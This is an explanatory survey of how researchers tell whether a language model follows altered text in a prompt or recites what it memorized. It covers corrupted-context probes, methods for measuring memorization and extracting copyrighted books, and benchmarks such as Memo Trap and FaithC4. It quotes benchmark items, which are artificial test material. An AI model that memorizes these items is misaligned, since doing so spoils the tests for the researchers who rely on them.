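# Distinguishing reasoning from memorization in language models when context conflicts with memorized text

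## What happens when a prompt contradicts a memorized text

Some texts, such as scripture, song lyrics and the openings of famous novels, recur so often in a language model's training data that the model can reproduce them word for word. A prompt sometimes contradicts one of these texts, as when someone pastes in a well-known sentence with one word changed and asks about it. The model may answer from the sentence in the prompt, or it may give the version it memorized. Researchers create such contradictions on purpose because the answer is a clue to what drives the model's output.

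The context is all the text or images in the prompt. Stored knowledge is the facts and patterns in the model's weights after training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the common technical name for this, parametric knowledge. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and stored knowledge.

Such conflicts also arise in ordinary use. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the football World Cup. A model whose training ended before the 2026 final has memorized that Argentina are the world champions. A user who writes in the prompt that Spain beat Argentina wants the model to rely on the prompt. But users also want a model to resist false statements that an attacker has inserted into its input, so the model should not always favor either the prompt or its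 memory.

Charles Dickens opened *A Tale of Two Cities* with "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". Suppose a prompt changes this to "It was the best of times, it was the warmest of times" and asks what the second clause says. The context supports the answer "warmest", while anything the model has memorized of the original supports "worst".

### How context and weights produce an answer

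A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context};\ \text{weights})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) write the probability of a whole passage as a product of such terms, one for each token, with the same weights in every term. Each token the model produces is added to the context for the next prediction. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" should receive the highest probability as the next word, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a much lower one still.

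Every answer depends on both the context and the weights. The model needs its weights even to copy "warmest" from the prompt, because without them it can't process the prompt at all. Recall also needs the context, since the words "It was the best of times" trigger the recall of Dickens. The conflict is between two candidate words competing for probability.

In an invented example, a model gives "warmest" a probability of 0.55 and "worst" 0.40. If the software always picks the most likely token, it prints "warmest" every time, and the output doesn't show how likely "worst" was. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it prints "worst" about four times in ten. This is why Fouilhé and colleagues record the probabilities of the in-context and memorized answers as well as the words the model prints.

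### What the model may have stored

"The model remembers the line" can mean several things, one of which is that the model has memorized the passage itself. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs (2025)* gives a common definition of memorization, in which a model given the opening of a training text exactly reproduces what came next. For Dickens, the model would continue with "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of foolishness" and the text after it.

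A stored fact is less tied to exact wording than a memorized text is. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering one exact sentence that says so. *FictionalQA* (2025) similarly distinguishes factual from verbatim memorization. A model could know that *A Tale of Two Cities* opens by contrasting the best of times with the worst and still be unable to recite the paragraph.

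The model may instead have memorized a solution, meaning the answer to a question in its training data. Quiz pages ask readers to complete the Dickens quotation, and the answer is "worst". Augenstein raises the same worry about benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, because a model trained on the test questions can recall the answers instead of working them out.

The last possibility is a language prior, a model's general expectation of which words are likely, which requires no memory of Dickens. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that a model trained to predict the next word should be sensitive to the probability of an answer, even in tasks where only one answer is correct and probability ought to be irrelevant. Writers often pair "best" with "worst" and rarely write "the warmest of times", so a model that had never seen the novel might still lean towards "worst".

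All of these push the model toward "worst" in the Dickens example, so that answer alone makes it hard to tell which one was responsible. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a work on modified linguistics puzzles, acknowledges that an answer contradicting the modified puzzle may come from literal memorization of the published solution, language priors, or some combination, and that its test does not separate them.

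### Four possible responses

The model may follow the supplied text and answer "it was the warmest of times". This is context-following, which means giving the answer that the supplied text implies, by whatever process. If the same model completes the line with "worst" when the altered version is absent, then the altered version changed the output. This doesn't show how the model produced its answer. It may never have memorized Dickens and so had no competing answer to overcome, or it may have copied the word in the corresponding position. The answer also doesn't show whether the model registered that the line was odd. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, use the term "silent adoption" for cases where a model follows a conflicting document and gives no sign of the conflict.

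The model may instead recite "it was the worst of times". Since "worst" appears nowhere in the prompt, the model cannot have copied the answer from there. It may have failed to process "warmest", corrected it as a typing error, or treated the question as one about the novel. Recitation alone is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot work from the supplied text.

A model may also reply only that the passage looks like a misquotation of Dickens. The prompt doesn't name Dickens, so both the altered wording and stored information influenced the reply. The reply doesn't show which version the model would use if a task required one of them.

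The fullest response is to follow the prompt and flag the conflict, giving both versions and the source of each, as in "The clause reads 'it was the warmest of times', though Dickens wrote 'worst'." *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) reports a similar proposal, that models should generate one answer from stored knowledge and another from the context. Even this response does not show what process produced it, since a habit of correcting misquotations, learned in training, could lead to the same sentence.

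Whether following and flagging is a good response depends on the task. Luo and colleagues treat "flagged adoption" as a failure because the documents in their tests are wrong and the model had the right answer without them. The Dickens question is only about the wording of the clause, so the same behaviour is close to ideal there. Some models write out intermediate steps before the final answer and can mention a conflict in one but not the other, so Luo and colleagues score the steps and the answer separately.

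### The parts of a corrupted-context probe

A corrupted-context probe gives a model an altered version of familiar material and checks whether its answer matches the alteration or the original. The probe needs an original, an alteration, an instruction and a scoring rule. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) describes one in enough detail to show how these parts work together.

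They take 111 facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and change each into a plausible false version, such as that Sydney is the capital. They put the false line at the start, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines, in which the other statements are true and unrelated. The altered line has to imply a different answer from the original, because otherwise the test cannot show whether the model used the prompt or its memory. When Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) alter novels in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, they also replace a speaker's name with one of the same gender that the book never uses, so a model can hardly get the new name by remembering the book.

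Sadi and colleagues instruct the model to answer only from the text, which they precede with two worked examples that use invented facts. A response counts as following the context if it contains the planted answer as a whole word and does not contain the true one. If it contains the true answer but not the planted one, it counts as falling back on the model's prior answer.

Rules like this take little computation and are easy to reproduce, but they can misclassify responses. "The clause reads 'warmest', though Dickens wrote 'worst'" contains both words, so it would count as neither answer. This matters little in Sadi and colleagues' experiments, which allow only twelve new tokens and use models without assistant training, but it could badly distort the count for a chatbot that gives long answers. Fouilhé and colleagues also use a rule that compares the probabilities of the two candidate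 answers and takes the higher. This rule always picks one of the two, so it can't record a response that flags the conflict or gives a third answer such as "coldest". Luo and colleagues have a second language model read each response and judge whether it points out the conflict.

Two simple proportions summarize the results:

$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{\text{answers that fit the altered text}}{\text{all altered prompts}}$$

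$$\text{recitation rate} = \frac{\text{answers that give the original}}{\text{all altered prompts}}$$

If a model gets 100 altered prompts, follows the altered text on 70, recites the memorized text on 20 and does something else on 10, its following rate is 0.70 and its recitation rate is 0.20. The two rates need not add up to one. A response that follows the altered text and also flags the conflict belongs with the 70, and one that flags the conflict without answering belongs with the 10. A careful researcher also counts flags separately. Excluding the 10 other responses from the denominator raises the recitation rate to 20/90, or about 0.22. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes a recitation rate for stored facts from earlier work, called the memorization ratio, which is the proportion of conflict examples in which the model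 keeps its prior answer.

### Four controls

The rates mean little until the researcher has ruled out simpler explanations. The simplest is that the model followed the text in the prompt because it had not memorized the original. A memory check, which tests separately whether the model has memorized the original, rules this out. Sadi and colleagues ask for each fact once without any context. Luo and colleagues keep only questions that every model in their study answers correctly at least 80% of the time without the misleading document. Researchers can't assume that a model has memorized a text because it is famous or easy to find online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that presence on the web does not prove memorization. In the Dickens case, giving the model the first clause and getting "worst" would be a weak check, because the language prior predicts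 the same word. Getting several further clauses in the right order would be much stronger evidence. Methods of detecting memorization differ largely in how they handle such problems.

A model might also give the original answer because it missed the change. To test for this, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use a "counterfactual comprehension check" in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. This is a much easier question whose answer still depends on the altered condition. When they ask a model to add numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, they also ask it which number follows a given one. A model that gets the easy question right and the addition wrong has at least registered the base. Wu and colleagues admit that they judge by intuition which questions are easier. The Dickens question is already almost as easy as a comprehension check, so a researcher would have to ask something even simpler, such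 as whether the word "warmest" occurs anywhere in the prompt.

The prompt may also be ambiguous. A model that answers "worst" may have interpreted the question differently than the researcher intended. An instruction that names the source to use removes this ambiguity. In *Task Matters* (2025), some prompts instruct the model to ignore its own beliefs and rely solely on the passage, while others call for stored knowledge. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), which studies models that transcribe images of documents, uses the instruction "Transcribe everything exactly as it appears — do not correct or fix any words." Adding such an instruction changes what the probe measures, from what the model does by default to whether it can stick to the text on request. Both are reasonable things to test, but a result for one should not be treated as a result for the other.

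The remaining control is a baseline with unfamiliar text, which tests whether the model would get an odd word wrong in any sentence. The researcher runs the same task on material with no memorized original, such as "It was the best of bridges, it was the warmest of bridges". If the model reports "warmest" there but "worst" in the altered Dickens line, familiarity is the likely cause. If it writes "worst" in both, the language prior is enough to explain the error. Du and colleagues illustrate the contrast with one prompt in which Harry Potter hugs Voldemort and another in which Susie hugs Alia. Stored knowledge that the wizards are enemies may affect the model's answer about how friendly they are, while the context is almost the only source of information about Susie and Alia. Michel and colleagues use a novel published after their model's training data ends. The baseline should be about as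 odd as the altered text, because otherwise a difference in results could come from oddity rather than familiarity.

### Does following the context show reasoning?

If a probe has all of these controls and the model still answers "warmest", the context affected the answer despite a memory that the model demonstrably has. This does not by itself show reasoning, because a few lines of ordinary code could find the words after the comma, print them, and achieve a perfect context-following rate.

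The term "reasoning" can hide the difference between following the context and reasoning about it. Michel and colleagues sort their model's answers into "memorization" and "reasoning", where "reasoning" means that the answer fits the altered passage. In their limitations section, they write that they cannot be sure the model reasons as a human would, and that they use the word to mean processing the context and giving it priority over the memorized passage. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, where reasoning is a search through intermediate steps. Theirs is one of several competing definitions.

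A harder question can at least rule out simply copying from the prompt. If a model is asked whether the two clauses of the altered line describe opposites, it has to get from "best" and "warmest" to "no", a word that the prompt does not contain. But the researcher still sees only the output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that results on a finite set of tests do not guarantee which mechanism produced the behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes behavioural evidence from two kinds that require looking inside the model: evidence of what information its internal activity encodes, and evidence of whether the model uses that information to produce the answer.

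## How researchers show that a model has memorized a text

A corrupted-context probe needs a check that the model memorized the original text, because a model cannot recite text it never memorized. Some tests with altered riddles check this by asking the model to finish the original riddle. The more developed methods come from research on privacy and copyright, where researchers test whether a model can reproduce its training data.

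### Prefix extraction

In prefix extraction, a researcher splits a passage from the training data into an opening (the prefix) and the text that follows (the suffix), gives the model only the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 50 tokens for each part as a common choice and notes that most earlier work required an exact match.

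In the simplest version the software always picks the most likely next token, so a single wrong word that the model narrowly prefers is enough to fail the test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore compute the probability of the whole suffix:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p(\text{suffix token } t \mid \text{prefix and earlier suffix tokens})$$

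Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will produce a given suffix by running the real passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each actual next token in the suffix. They don't have to generate thousands of continuations. A 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.5% if each token has a probability of 90%, and less than one in a quadrillion if each has 50%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or about one try in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

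They applied this to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They took 100-token windows starting every ten characters through each book, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

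Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage was 91% when the researchers counted only suffixes with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% when they raised the cut-off to 50%. At the 1% cut-off, the same model covered 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. The older Llama 1 65B covered 25% of *Harry Potter* at that cut-off and Pythia 12B covered 0.4%, although all three models were trained on Books3. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", and with some help at chapter breaks, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of *Harry Potter*.

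Average memorization rates hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, yet it had memorized practically all of *1984*. So a researcher who builds a probe has to check that the model being tested has memorized the specific passage used, even if the book is known to be in the training data.

Failure to extract a text is weaker evidence that a model hasn't memorized it than successful extraction is that it has. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so a researcher who stopped at 50 tokens would have missed most of the memorized text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these are averages and also depend on the extraction procedure.

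### Why a matching string is not proof

A model can reproduce a text it never memorized, for example when the prompt is "repeat after me" followed by the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a chat model given this instruction repeated training and non-training passages equally often, so repeating a passage this way is not evidence that the model memorized it.

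They also describe an earlier method, in which researchers search for an odd, optimized prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. A short enough prompt counts as evidence that the model memorized the sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the method finds such a prompt for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorized that remark, so the method can't show that it memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

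A model can sometimes complete a passage because the text is predictable, so researchers run the same procedure on similar texts that the model cannot have seen and use the results as a baseline. One such comparison tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% on the newer ones. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

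The clause "it was the worst of times" is shorter than even the 10-token suffixes, which is another reason completing it is weak evidence.

For a single passage, the comparison gives a p-value, which is small if few unseen texts score as high as the passage does:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen texts that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of unseen texts}}$$

If 4 of 999 unseen texts score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. This p-value is reliable only if the unseen texts resemble the passage in source, format, length and anything else that affects predictability.

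The book study had controls of this kind. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training, they extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, still reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that Phi 4 had probably seen elsewhere.

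Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the link between training data and output more directly. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected the 50-token sequences that each could complete exactly, deleted those sequences from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted every window that shared any five-token run with a sequence, the retrained models completed about 1%.

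The surviving completions had ordinary explanations. The researchers traced some of them to near-copies still in the data. Under the strictest filter, most survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a near-copy should count as training data, so these completions do reflect memory. They are right in the case of a probe, since it doesn't matter which copy of Dickens the model learned from. The simple patterns are a problem for prefix extraction, because a model can complete them without having stored the passage.

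Memorization can also be too weak to matter in a probe. Measured by matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest is so improbable that generating it would take longer than the age of the universe. Memorization that weak has little effect when a word in the prompt conflicts with it, so a probe needs an original text that the model readily produces.

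### Contextual memorization

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) define memorization in a way that accounts for how predictable the text is. A model asked to count from 1 to 1,000 will probably succeed without having memorized that string. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, and so needs to memorize less to recite the paragraph.

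Their measure, contextual memorization, compares two training runs. One includes the string $s$ in its data $D$, and the other uses the same data without $s$. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the researchers measure the loss on $s$, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. The string counts as memorized from the first epoch $e$ at which

$$\text{loss}(M_e(D), s) < \min_{e^*} \text{loss}(M_{e^*}(D \setminus \{s\}), s)$$

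Here $M_e(D)$ is the model after $e$ epochs on $D$, and the right-hand side is the lowest loss that the other run ever reaches on $s$. In words, the model predicts the string better than it could have by learning the language from everything else. The score is the size of the improvement as a fraction of that best loss:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{best loss without } s - \text{loss with } s}{\text{best loss without } s}$$

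The table applies this to two strings, using invented numbers. The last column applies a cruder rule that counts any string as memorized if its loss is below a fixed threshold, which Ghosh and colleagues set at 0.2 in one experiment.

| String | Best loss without it | Loss after training on it | Score | Below 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a novel | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Counting to 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Yes |

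The fixed threshold picks out the counting string and misses the novel, though training on the novel made far more difference. (With natural logarithms, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 0.50 raises the typical probability per token from about 14% to 61%.)

The two rules also disagreed when Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar. By the fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent of three strings first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. Contextual memorization reversed the order because the frequent string shared more of its structure with the rest of the data. The model could predict that string fairly well without training on it, so the threshold for counting it as memorized was higher.

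An older measure, counterfactual memorization, compares the two runs epoch by epoch instead of using the second run's best result. It is never stricter than the contextual measure, because the second run may keep improving after the two runs diverge.

The drawback is that the method in principle requires a new training run for every string. Ghosh and colleagues reduce the number of runs by substituting unseen strings of similar frequency, which works well in an artificial grammar but is harder to arrange for a Dickens novel. Deleting the novel from a web-scale dataset would also leave many quotations of its first line. A model trained without the novel would then still predict the line very well, and the score would understate how much the original model had memorized. Matched comparison approximates the same method with less computation, because it tests one model on two texts and doesn't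 require training a second model.

### How the surroundings affect recall

Prefix extraction usually gives the model only the prefix. A probe changes part of the text and adds instructions, a question and often a chat format. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether such additions matter. They took 50,000 web passages and measured the probability of a 32-token suffix in three conditions: with the prefix alone, after a related document, and after an unrelated document. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million.

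The effect of adding a related document depended on the length of the prefix. With 32-token prefixes, Llama 3 8B had 116 extractable suffixes without added text and 95 after a related document. Of all the suffixes extractable in either condition, about 72% were extractable in both. With 128-token prefixes, this overlap rose to 91%, and the related document slightly increased the total, from 659 to 672. Most of the suffixes that were extractable in only one condition were close to the cut-off.

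In individual cases, adding text before a passage could change its probability enormously. Given three lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 8B assigned the following lines a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. The probability rose to about 1.5 in 10,000 after retrieved text that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence. Added text could also lower the probability, as with a piece of business-directory boilerplate that the same model assigned about 6% on its own and practically zero after a question about factor analysis.

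Chat formatting substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and prefix length, and it had a larger overall effect than the documents. The formatting places a marker between the prefix and the suffix, so the model has to begin a reply instead of continuing the text.

Recall also depends on where in the text the prompt starts. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a mixture of web pages and public-domain books, repeating some book excerpts up to 128 times. Each excerpt filled the model's 8,192-token context window. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times. Recall fell sharply when the prompt started further into the excerpt, and longer prompts only partly restored it.

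In a further experiment, they put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the repeated passages during training. The 8B model then reproduced almost nothing from passages it had seen 128 times, and its output overlapped with the originals no more than unrelated texts do. This failed extraction did not mean that the model had no memory of the passages. Its perplexity on them, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, was 3.6, against 82 for passages it had seen once.

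Satvaty and colleagues found that recall with long prefixes was much more stable than Xu and colleagues had found, even though the documents they added also moved the prefix later in the window. The difference may arise because Xu and colleagues always showed a repeated excerpt at the same position, whereas copies of a popular web text appear at many positions. If so, positional fragility may be milder for a line as widely quoted as Dickens's.

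A probe's memory check and its test may measure different things. A model might complete the Dickens paragraph from a bare prefix but fail to recall it inside a chat message with instructions and a question. If it then answers "warmest", the prompt may have overridden a memory that was barely active. A better check keeps the probe's format and instructions, supplies the original text up to the word before the alteration, and measures the probability of the original word. The same measurement on unfamiliar text should serve as a baseline.

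### Scoring the tokens of a written-out solution

The methods described so far look for a known passage. A model that solves a problem step by step mostly writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, but familiar phrases could still influence individual words. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, a method that looks for this influence.

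For each token, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates and looks up how often each one occurs in the training data together with some part of the current text. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between probability and frequency, which compares the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{20} d_i^2}{20(20^2-1)}$$

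A value of 1 means the model ranks the candidates exactly by their frequency in the training data, and −1 means the reverse order.

STIM calculates this correlation for three different parts of the text. The local score uses the words immediately before the token. The mid-range score uses five influential words from earlier in the model's answer, and the long-range score uses the five words in the question that most influence the token. In one example, a model miscounts how often "pitanga", a fruit, occurs in a list and writes "appearing 5 times". The wrong "5" scores 0.81 locally, 0.24 at mid-range and 0.03 at long range, which suggests that the model was completing a common phrase instead of counting.

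Li and colleagues applied STIM to OLMo 2 13B on word problems, arithmetic formulas, counting and capitalization, each in an ordinary and an unusual version. Accuracy on word problems fell from 82% to 26% when the problems used rarer kinds of numbers, such as decimals or base 2. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones in the ordinary versions but lower scores in the unusual versions, as would happen if the model fell back on familiar patterns that no longer applied.

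The local score was the highest of the three for between 44% and 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task and version. These figures don't show how many errors local memorization caused, because one of the three scores has to be highest even when all of them are low, and a correlation with frequency does not establish a cause. STIM did find wrong tokens more often than chance. The token with the highest score in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random.

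STIM also uses "memorization" to cover more than memorized text. A model can prefer "5" after "appearing" without having memorized any passage, and such a preference is closer to a language prior. STIM is therefore better suited to finding where familiar wording may have caused an error in a solution than to showing that the model has memorized a particular text.

### When the training data are secret

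Most leading models' developers don't disclose their training data, which rules out several of these methods. STIM requires a searchable copy of the data. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with one, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved under 5% of the word problems. Measuring contextual memorization requires the data and the means to train on them again.

Prefix extraction remains possible, and a long exact match is still good evidence of memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted enough distinctive text from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models to conclude that the developers had trained them on at least parts of some books, though they had not disclosed this.

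Matched comparison becomes less certain because the researcher has to find texts that the model has not seen. Researchers usually choose recent publications, but these can quote older ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used the 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a control for *The Hunger Games* and had to remove the newer novel's quotations from Poe's "The Raven". Some classics have no close match. The same researchers point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, and Dickens will not write another novel either. A researcher can use other unseen prose, but style may then account for part of any difference in the model's results.

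When the training data is secret, it is also hard to know whether the altered text is new to the model. The data may already include it, because people parody famous lines and researchers publish their test questions. If "it was the warmest of times" was in the training data, a model that answers "warmest" could be drawing on memory as well as on the prompt.

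## Tests that ask models to copy or continue altered text

The simplest corrupted-context tests give a model an altered text to copy or finish. Two early examples came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. It attributes the decline on four of them to a "strong prior", meaning that what a model learned in training outweighs the prompt. Two of the four, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, use altered sentences. Another, Redefine, gives familiar symbols new values and so tests more than copying.

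### Memo Trap

One Memo Trap prompt reads "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The proverb ends in "fonder", so the model has to write "heavy" instead to follow the instruction. The task has 936 prompts, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

Rather than having the model write an answer, the researchers compute the probability it gives to two endings, "heavy." and "fonder.", and count the likelier one as its choice. If a model gives "heavy." a probability of 2% and "fonder." 6% (invented numbers), it gets the item wrong, even though it would most likely have written neither. Random guessing scores 50%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that favours "fonder" might be starting a longer correct ending, such as "fonder of all things heavy". A full stop after each option rules this out, and the example they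 print has one.

The contest covered several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Training compute ranged from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. In most series, accuracy fell with each increase in model size. GPT-4, which the researchers added after the contest, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Memo Trap doesn't check whether models have memorized the quotations it uses, so the drop in accuracy as models get larger could reflect both how many of the quotations they have memorized and how poorly they override the ones they know.

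### Resisting Correction

In Resisting Correction, the prompt tells the model to repeat its input, shows a few sentences, each with an exact copy, and then gives a sentence containing an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt also includes the start of the copy, up to "follow", and the test compares the probabilities of "prios" and "priors" as the next word.

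Some of the 7,344 items alter a famous line instead. One gives "All that glisters is not glib", where Shakespeare wrote "gold". This item closely resembles the Dickens example. A model that writes "gold" may be reciting Shakespeare, whereas a model that writes "priors" in the typing-error item needs only to know how to spell the word. The task's overall accuracy combines both kinds of item.

Small models usually copied the odd word, and larger ones replaced it more often. In a few series the largest models did better again, though Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model beat its smallest. The decline with size was steeper in an Anthropic series and an OpenAI series that had extra training on human judgments of their answers. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, since such training is meant to make models better at following instructions. Perhaps the human judges preferred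 tidy text, but the contest didn't test that.

### The trends partly reverse in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. The largest PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. The table shows accuracy in percent for four model sizes, in billions of parameters (weights).

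| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, original prompt | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, plus one solved item | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, plus one item solved step by step | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction, original prompt | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction, plus one solved item | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
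| Resisting Correction, plus one item solved step by step | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.4 |

With the original prompts, accuracy drops and then climbs as models get larger, which Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. On Memo Trap the climb is modest, and McKenzie and colleagues describe it as a slight uptick. The largest model still chose the famous ending about three times in five, so its accuracy was below both chance and the smallest model's.

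The proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as finishing the famous quotation. Small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. This fits Memo Trap, where the smallest PaLM scores close to 50%, but it fits poorly with Resisting Correction, where the same model scores 93%. Small models already seem able to copy a word well, and increasing their size at first makes them worse at it.

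Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the largest model's score from 40% to 66% on Memo Trap and from 83% to 98% on Resisting Correction. The model could therefore override its memory in many of the cases it had originally failed, once an example made the task clear.

The step-by-step scores have no 50% floor, because the model had to write out its answer and match the target exactly. Wei and colleagues attribute the smallest model's collapse to its limited ability to reason in steps. When they replaced the example with the instruction "Let's think step by step", no model they tried exceeded 1.1% on Memo Trap. The models often failed to answer, producing only blank lines, which doesn't show whether they would have recited the memorized text.

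### Newer models

These models are several years old, so GPT-4's score on Memo Trap is not a reliable guide to how current systems perform. There appear to be no published accuracy figures by model size for 2025 or 2026 models on either task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that longer reasoning mostly kept accuracy about the same or improved it. It compared short and long reasoning within each model, so its results don't show how accuracy changes with model size.

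The closest newer test is a category of *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against habits models pick up in training. This category asks for text with deliberate flaws. On its 43 English prompts, scored by another language model, o3 got 88% and GPT-5 got 84%, both at high reasoning settings, while GPT-4.1 got 45%. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B got 47% in a version with a thinking mode, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and 14% in a version without one. Thinking seems to help a good deal here, but the models only have to break a habit of writing correctly, which involves no memorized passage.

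### FaithC4: altered words on a page image

Vision-language models (VLMs) are language models that also accept images, and people increasingly use them to transcribe scanned pages. People used to do this with optical character recognition (OCR) programs such as Tesseract, which work from the shapes of the characters and have little or no language model that could override what the shapes show. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* compares the two approaches on FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean).

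The researchers altered about 5% of the characters in each of a set of ordinary web documents. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random replacement turns the word into a string like "xkpmewqi", and visual substitution swaps in similar-looking letters, as in "stsndord". They didn't scramble the Chinese pages, because written Chinese doesn't separate words. They rendered each page in clear type so that the altered text was always legible. They tested 15 systems: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five that specialize in OCR and two traditional OCR programs. The prompt for the general-purpose models was "Extract all text from this document image. Output document text only."

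The main measure is the word error rate, which treats the altered text as the correct answer:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words missed} + \text{words added}}{\text{words on the page}}$$

On English pages, the alterations raised this rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialized models, and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose models. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

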